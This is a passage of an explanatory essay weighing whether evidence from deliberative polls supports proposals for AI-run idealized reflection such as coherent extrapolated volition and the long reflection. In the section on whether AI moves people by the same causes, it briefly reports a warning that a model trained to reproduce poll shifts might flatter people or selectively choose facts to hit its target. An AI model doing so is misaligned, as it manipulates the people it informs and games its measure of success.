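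Simulating people one at a time is also unreliable. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), researchers asked 391 people about basic income, penalty shootouts or weight-loss drugs, showed them three messages from other participants, and asked again. They then gave AI models each person's characteristics, initial opinion and messages, and asked them to predict the new opinion. Real people moved only slightly, towards more balanced positions, and the models struggled to reproduce these changes. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups can agree too readily even when a question has a right answer.

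Better models might do better, but the newer ones that Jang and colleagues tested, including two versions of GPT-6, still failed. Richer information about each person might also help, because five facts from a survey record leave out most of what shapes a person's reaction to an argument. A model that had followed someone's reasoning for years would have much more information. The test would still be to record the model's prediction of how a real person will change, then let the person deliberate and compare the two.

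Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated discussions to find arguments for people to consider. Their simulated participants nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave during a debate. The researchers couldn't check whether these included the reasons that matter to real Koreans, because the surveys recorded people's opinions but not their arguments.

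## From a weekend of discussion to idealized reflection run by AI

The experiments with AI lasted minutes, or at most a few months. Proposals that rely on idealized reflection involve a much longer process, and in some of them AI systems would do most of the thinking. Whether deliberative polls can help predict the outcome depends on what people, or models of people, would have to do under these proposals.

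### What the proposals ask for

The idea of idealized reflection draws on full-information accounts of a person's good, according to which what is good for someone is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeated and vivid exposure to those facts. Someone who wants to be a surgeon only because they imagine their family's pride might lose the desire after vividly picturing the work enough times.

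In Peter Railton's version, from 1986, the question is what a person, if fully informed, would want their actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, an ill traveller who craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated and needs clear fluids. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. Deliberative polls are meant to approximate a similar ideal, the attitude people would hold after full consideration, for one policy at a time.

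The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to all of humanity and gave the work to an AI. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would have to model how people influence each other, because Yudkowsky did not want to know what each person would become "alone in a padded cell". It would act where the resulting wishes agreed.

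Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point, since people might turn out to want some other process or none at all, and he warned that he might drop the idea within a year. He also named three things that could make the result hard to use. Deliberation research offers a rough counterpart to each:

| Problem | Meaning | Closest evidence from deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | A person's extrapolated wish is unpredictable | How much a person's final view depends on which group they join |
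| Muddle | A person's wishes contradict each other | How well people's preferences fit their reasons |
| Distance | The result would be hard to explain to the person today | Whether people recognise and endorse their own changes |

The greater these problems are, the more cautious the AI should be, especially about telling people what to do. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not a good reason to fill everyone's life with them.

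The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed the long reflection, in which people do the reflecting themselves. Ord describes three phases in passages from his book *The Precipice*, collected in *What is existential security*. Humanity first makes the risk of destroying its own future low and keeps it low, then reflects, and only then sets out to achieve its potential. In a Future of Life Institute interview about the book, also titled *The Precipice*, he says we can leave the question of what goodness is for later, as long as we avoid the worst outcomes now. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists proposed lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years MacAskill suggested in a 2018 interview.

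In the same interview, MacAskill said it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred that they supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people kept the final judgment, at least at first. AI would therefore advise people during the long reflection rather than predict their conclusions, as it would in Yudkowsky's proposal.

### Objections to the ideal self

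All of these proposals except the long reflection assume there is a fact about what a better-informed version of someone would want. David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts can affect people differently depending on how they are presented. A table of deaths and a film of one funeral may both inform someone about an epidemic, but Brandt's requirement of vividness doesn't settle which to use. Poll organisers face this problem too, since groups in *Shaping Our Future* followed their speakers more closely when the speakers told anecdotes.

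David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could compare all the lives open to them from a single point of view. A person may have to live a life to know what it is like, and some lives require not knowing about other kinds of life. Someone who has been a film star can't find out what it is like to grow up in a village where nobody has seen a film. Erasing their memory before each new life doesn't obviously help, because they would still have to compare the lives afterwards using one particular set of tastes.

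Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person who could take in that much information might have such a different character that their wishes would have no special authority for the original person. Carlsmith gives an extreme example, an ideal self with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants a world full of complicated patterns of light, can't explain why, and insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doubts whether he should believe it.

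He also argues that many different processes could count as idealization, and that nothing singles out one of them as the right one. Facts alone can't, because a fully informed person still has to decide, for example, how far to trust a simple moral principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. The person's present views about how to reflect can't either, because they may conflict with each other, and treating them as decisive would put them beyond criticism. Appealing to the views the person would have after ideal reflection is circular. Someone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you approve of the brainwashing.

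Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would probably call this change a corruption before reading the novel and an insight afterwards. Carlsmith accepts that most of a person's possible ideal selves may agree on some things, such as not devoting their life to eating bricks. But he would treat these selves as advisers whom he can choose to follow or ignore.

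These problems barely arise in a weekend of deliberation, because participants can usually understand the arguments that changed their views, and they go home recognisably the same people. The problems grow as reflection gets longer and changes people more, so the polls provide evidence about the cases where these objections are weakest.

### Four premises

To get from deliberative polls to a forecast of where AI-run reflection would lead, and a reason to trust the result, someone would need to accept these premises:

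1. Deliberation brings people nearer to their full-consideration attitudes.
2. Different sound procedures end in the same place.
3. More reflection continues the first movement.
4. An AI process moves people by the same causes.

The inference depends on all four. If each independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 24 per cent. The evidence for them varies a lot.

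### Nearer to full consideration

There is good evidence that deliberation corrects factual mistakes. In Manchester, far more participants knew the size of Britain's prison population after the weekend than before. Even without observing the attitude a person would hold after full consideration, we can know that it wouldn't rest on a mistake of this kind.

Correcting one mistake can move someone further from the attitude they would hold with all the facts if another mistake had been cancelling it out. For example, a hypothetical participant's support for prison might be 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. She underestimates its cost, which raises her support by 0.2, and underestimates how much crime it prevents, which lowers it by 0.2. With all the facts, she would still be at 0.6. If she learns only about the cost, she moves to 0.4. She knows more, but her policy attitude is worse by her own standards.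 A balanced briefing should reduce this risk, though organisers can't be sure that they have included everything that matters.

The usual rise in the deliberative reason index offers some support too, since the attitude a person would hold after full consideration should fit their reasons. But the index can also rise when people adjust their reasons to suit their preferences.

Researchers could test part of this premise by using a longer deliberation as a stand-in for full consideration. They could ask people for their views before the first weekend, after it, and after ten more weekends. If the first weekend usually moved people closer to their final views, a short deliberation would at least help predict the result of a longer one. It would still be unclear whether the longer deliberation had improved people's views.

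For now, the premise is plausible when a disagreement depends mostly on facts. It is much less clear what would count as getting nearer when someone has to choose between, say, liberty and equality, because there may be no single attitude they would reach with unlimited reflection.

### Different procedures, same destination

A few comparisons suggest that procedural details often have little effect on average opinion. Trials in Finland and Nepal found similar shifts whether human moderators or Stanford's automated platform moderated the discussions. In New Haven, groups ended up preferring a voluntary agreement between towns on tax revenue whether they discussed that issue or the airport first. This is one of the few tests of whether order matters, but it is a weak one because discussing an airport has little bearing on how to share taxes.

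In each of these cases, participants also had the same briefing materials or arguments regardless of procedure. A stronger test would randomly split one sample in half and have rival organisers each choose the experts and write the materials for one half.

Individuals are harder to predict than averages, since a person's final view depends partly on who else happens to be in their group. A lot of chance variation between individuals would undermine a claim about what one particular person "really" wants, even though a forecast of humanity's average opinion could still be accurate.

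Whether chance differences grow depends on whether reflection keeps drawing people back towards a particular view. A simple model is:

next view = *A\** + *r* × (current view − *A\**) + chance

Here *A\** is the full-consideration attitude, and *r* is the share of the distance from it that remains after each round. If *r* is 0.5, each round closes half the distance. If *r* is 1, attitudes have no tendency to move towards *A\** and change only by chance.

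As an invented example, suppose two copies of the same person reflect separately, and chance typically moves each of them by 0.05 per round. After one round the copies will typically be about 0.07 apart, whatever *r* is. After 25 rounds they will typically be about 0.35 apart if *r* is 1, but only about 0.08 apart if *r* is 0.5. A poll that lasts one weekend can't show which value of *r* is right, because the difference appears only in later rounds.

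Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, compares moral reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who start in the same spot and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but we can infer little from this about where they will be after a hundred miles. MacAskill was more hopeful in 2018, when he said that if there is a correct moral view, he would expect well-informed people with enough time to converge on it.

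Present agreement is also an unreliable sign of future agreement. Forethought points out that people with very different aims agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support better hospitals, but once everyone is healthy and rich, the two may want very different worlds. Deliberative polls mostly cover topics such as electricity, taxes and health insurance, so agreement in them may not extend to questions about which ultimate aims these policies should serve.

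People who came to share a moral theory could still disagree about how to apply it. For example, two people who both want to maximise pleasure could disagree about which experiences are the most pleasurable, including experiences nobody has had yet. Forethought sees no reason why people who start from different views should answer every such question the same way after reflection. If there are objective moral truths, people's beliefs are more likely to converge, but people might not want to act on what they learn.

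### Extending the first weekend

Across the 21 pooled polls, average opinion on an issue shifted by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table starts the average at the midpoint and shows three ways it could move over further weekends. Only the size of the first shift comes from real polls; the rest is invented.

| | Each shift is half the last | Every shift is the same | Views revert after each weekend |
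|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first weekend | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| End of weekend 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| End of weekend 2 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| End of weekend 6 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Long after the last weekend | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If each shift is half the previous one, the total approaches but never exceeds 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.18 as weekends are added. If every shift is the same size, the average reaches the end of the scale during the sixth weekend, since 0.5 ÷ 0.09 is about 5.6. If views revert to where they started, no shift remains.

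The pooled polls can't rule out any of these three possibilities, because all of them begin with the same shift. Nor can we use the polls to predict the direction of further change, because the 0.09 figure leaves out direction. Constant shifts would eventually reach the end of the questionnaire's scale, but people's views could keep changing in ways it doesn't record.

In the follow-up to America in One Room, most of the shift had faded within a year, so a change doesn't necessarily last once people stop deliberating. But because these participants had gone back to their ordinary lives, the follow-up gives little evidence about people who go on reflecting.

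The Irish assembly comes closer to a real series of weekends. Average support for changing the constitution in general, on a scale from 1 to 5, started at 3.63, rose by 0.23 during the first weekend, and ended at 4.05 after five weekends. If every weekend had added 0.23 and nothing had faded in between, support would have ended at 4.78. If each gain had been half the last, it would have ended at 4.08, close to the actual result.

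That close match with the halving pattern is mostly luck. The actual gains during the five weekends were 0.23, 0.19, 0.13, 0.21 and 0.04, and members lost some of them between meetings. Support ended well below the level that constant gains would have produced and well above where it began, so in this case the data count against both steady growth and complete reversion while the meetings continued. Later reversion remains possible, because the last of these surveys took place on the final day. There was also no control group, and the membership partly changed along the way.

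A shift in someone's views could also reverse. Someone might become steadily more convinced that we should aim to raise average happiness, and then realise that this could favour adding a miserable person to a world where everyone else is even more miserable. One argument like this can undo years of growing conviction, and we couldn't predict this from earlier surveys, however many we ran. Reflection that changes a person's values can also change their full-consideration attitude, so someone who has been moving steadily towards the original attitude might not continue to do so.

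### The same causes

The closest evidence for the fourth premise comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who found that opinion shifts after AI conversations partly matched those in deliberative polls, though the conversations did not bring people's views closer together. They warn that the similar shifts may have different mechanisms, and they advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

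A model trained in this way might learn to score well by flattering people or choosing facts selectively to produce the expected shifts. Hewitt and colleagues also raise the opposite problem. An AI system might give people accurate information that the original poll left out and so move them the other way, which would lower its score even though its influence was better than the poll's.

Knowing why people changed their views also helps predict how those views will change later. Suppose two people become more favourable to wind power by the same amount, one after learning that it has become cheaper and the other because a friendly chatbot kept agreeing with them. If the price then rises, the first person has a reason to change back, but the second may not, even though their earlier answers were the same.

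Researchers could test whether discussion with AI changes people's views in the same way as discussion with other people. They could give some human groups and some AI systems a sound argument to present, and give others the same argument with a serious flaw. If people noticed the flaw when talking to each other but not when talking to AI, the two processes would be working differently, even if the sound argument had changed views equally in both.

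How much this premise matters depends on what the AI does. Yudkowsky's proposal requires an accurate model of how people change their minds, and current AI systems don't provide one even for a three-day discussion of nuclear power. In MacAskill's version of the long reflection, people would make the judgments, so the AI wouldn't have to imitate them. But it could still influence their judgments through the arguments and experiences it chose, and much of AI's persuasive advantage over people comes from how much it can write.

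### Circularity and Neurath's boat

Even if all four premises were true, someone could ask why the result of deliberation should be a standard for anything. A deliberative poll gives everyone an equal chance to speak, asks people to listen to their opponents, and gives arguments more weight than rank or tradition. These rules already express values. People who believe that moral insight comes mainly from elders or scripture might design a process in which the young listen to the learned. Each side could then use its own process to justify its rules.

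Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that organisers can't choose briefing materials from a "view from nowhere", and that the method comes from Western liberal democracy and may not suit, for example, Confucian traditions. This is a practical form of Carlsmith's circle, because we need a procedure to decide which procedure is best, and we can't choose that one neutrally either.

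A common reply comes from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about AI, writing that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". His process would begin with rules the programmers had chosen and then determine what rules people would prefer.

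Deliberation research already contains small repairs of this kind. Organisers who value equal participation can learn that women in some groups are at less of a disadvantage under a different decision rule, and adopt it. Here they use equality to criticise one part of the procedure. Later they might question equality itself, for instance by asking whether someone directly affected by a policy should get more time to speak. They don't need a neutral starting point to do either.

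The analogy of sailors rebuilding their ship plank by plank is a good answer to the demand that we justify everything at once. But it doesn't show that people who start with different views will end up agreeing, so it can't support the premise that sound procedures converge. It also assumes that people know which of their views they have changed. They often don't notice, so a long reflection would need a record of what they thought at each stage and why.

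### Anchored and open-ended reflection

Some people would want AI-run reflection to stay tied to their present values. The AI could correct their factual errors and point out contradictions, but it couldn't discard their religion, say, or their concern for their family. Others would leave reflection open-ended and accept that it might change what they care about most. Forethought thinks that many people would accept only reflection that keeps certain beliefs fixed, and many might not want to follow ethical reflection at all. For example, someone who knew that after countless years of thought they would no longer see a reason to favour their own partner over strangers might still buy their partner a birthday present.

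The evidence is somewhat encouraging for people who want an anchor. Short deliberation seems mostly to correct beliefs, connect policies to values people already have, and help them form views on new questions. An anchored process could do all of this.

An anchor also has to be definite, but people's present values often conflict. Someone who values both personal freedom and obedience to tradition hasn't told the AI what to do when the two clash. Even when present values are clear, they may be wrong. Yudkowsky worries that later generations will see some ordinary practice of today the way we see slavery. If slaveholders in 1800 had anchored a long reflection to their own values, they might have ended up with better arguments for keeping slaves.

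In the pooled polls, well-run discussion did not routinely push groups towards extremes, which should somewhat reassure people who favour open-ended reflection. The reassurance is limited because those discussions lasted a few days and organisers set the questions. What someone stands to gain or lose from reflection also depends on how sure they already are. A person with no settled view about how to treat animals has little to lose, while someone who has spent their life defending animals might lose a commitment they consider more important than anything reflection could offer.

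MacAskill now describes the aim as "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards something good without having to know the destination in advance. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he compares this to the American Constitutional Convention, which could fix a way of making decisions and leave room for experiments. The research on deliberation suggests using that room to run many separate reflections with different materials, rather than a single large one, because a person's conclusions depend partly on who is in the group and what the group hears. If most of the reflections reached the same conclusion, that would be much better evidence for it than one group's confidence.

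AI could make such repetition easy, but a thousand runs of one model would not produce a thousand independent opinions. Even models from different companies might share errors. The six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested had very similar effects on people.

An intermediate design would let values change in short stages and ask people to approve each stage before the next began. This fits Yudkowsky's advice to be wary of conclusions that would be hard to explain to people now. But twenty shifts of 0.04 in the same direction would take someone from 0.1 to 0.9, and they might approve every one because it was so small.

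To guard against this, organisers could compare people's views at each stage with their original views as well as with their views at the previous stage. They could also keep a randomly chosen group out of the reflection, like the control group in a poll, and periodically ask its members to hear the arguments and say whether they agreed. If they objected, participants would have a reason to stop and check what had happened. An objection would not prove that the reflection had gone wrong, because the people outside might lack the background to follow it. Forethought gives the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.
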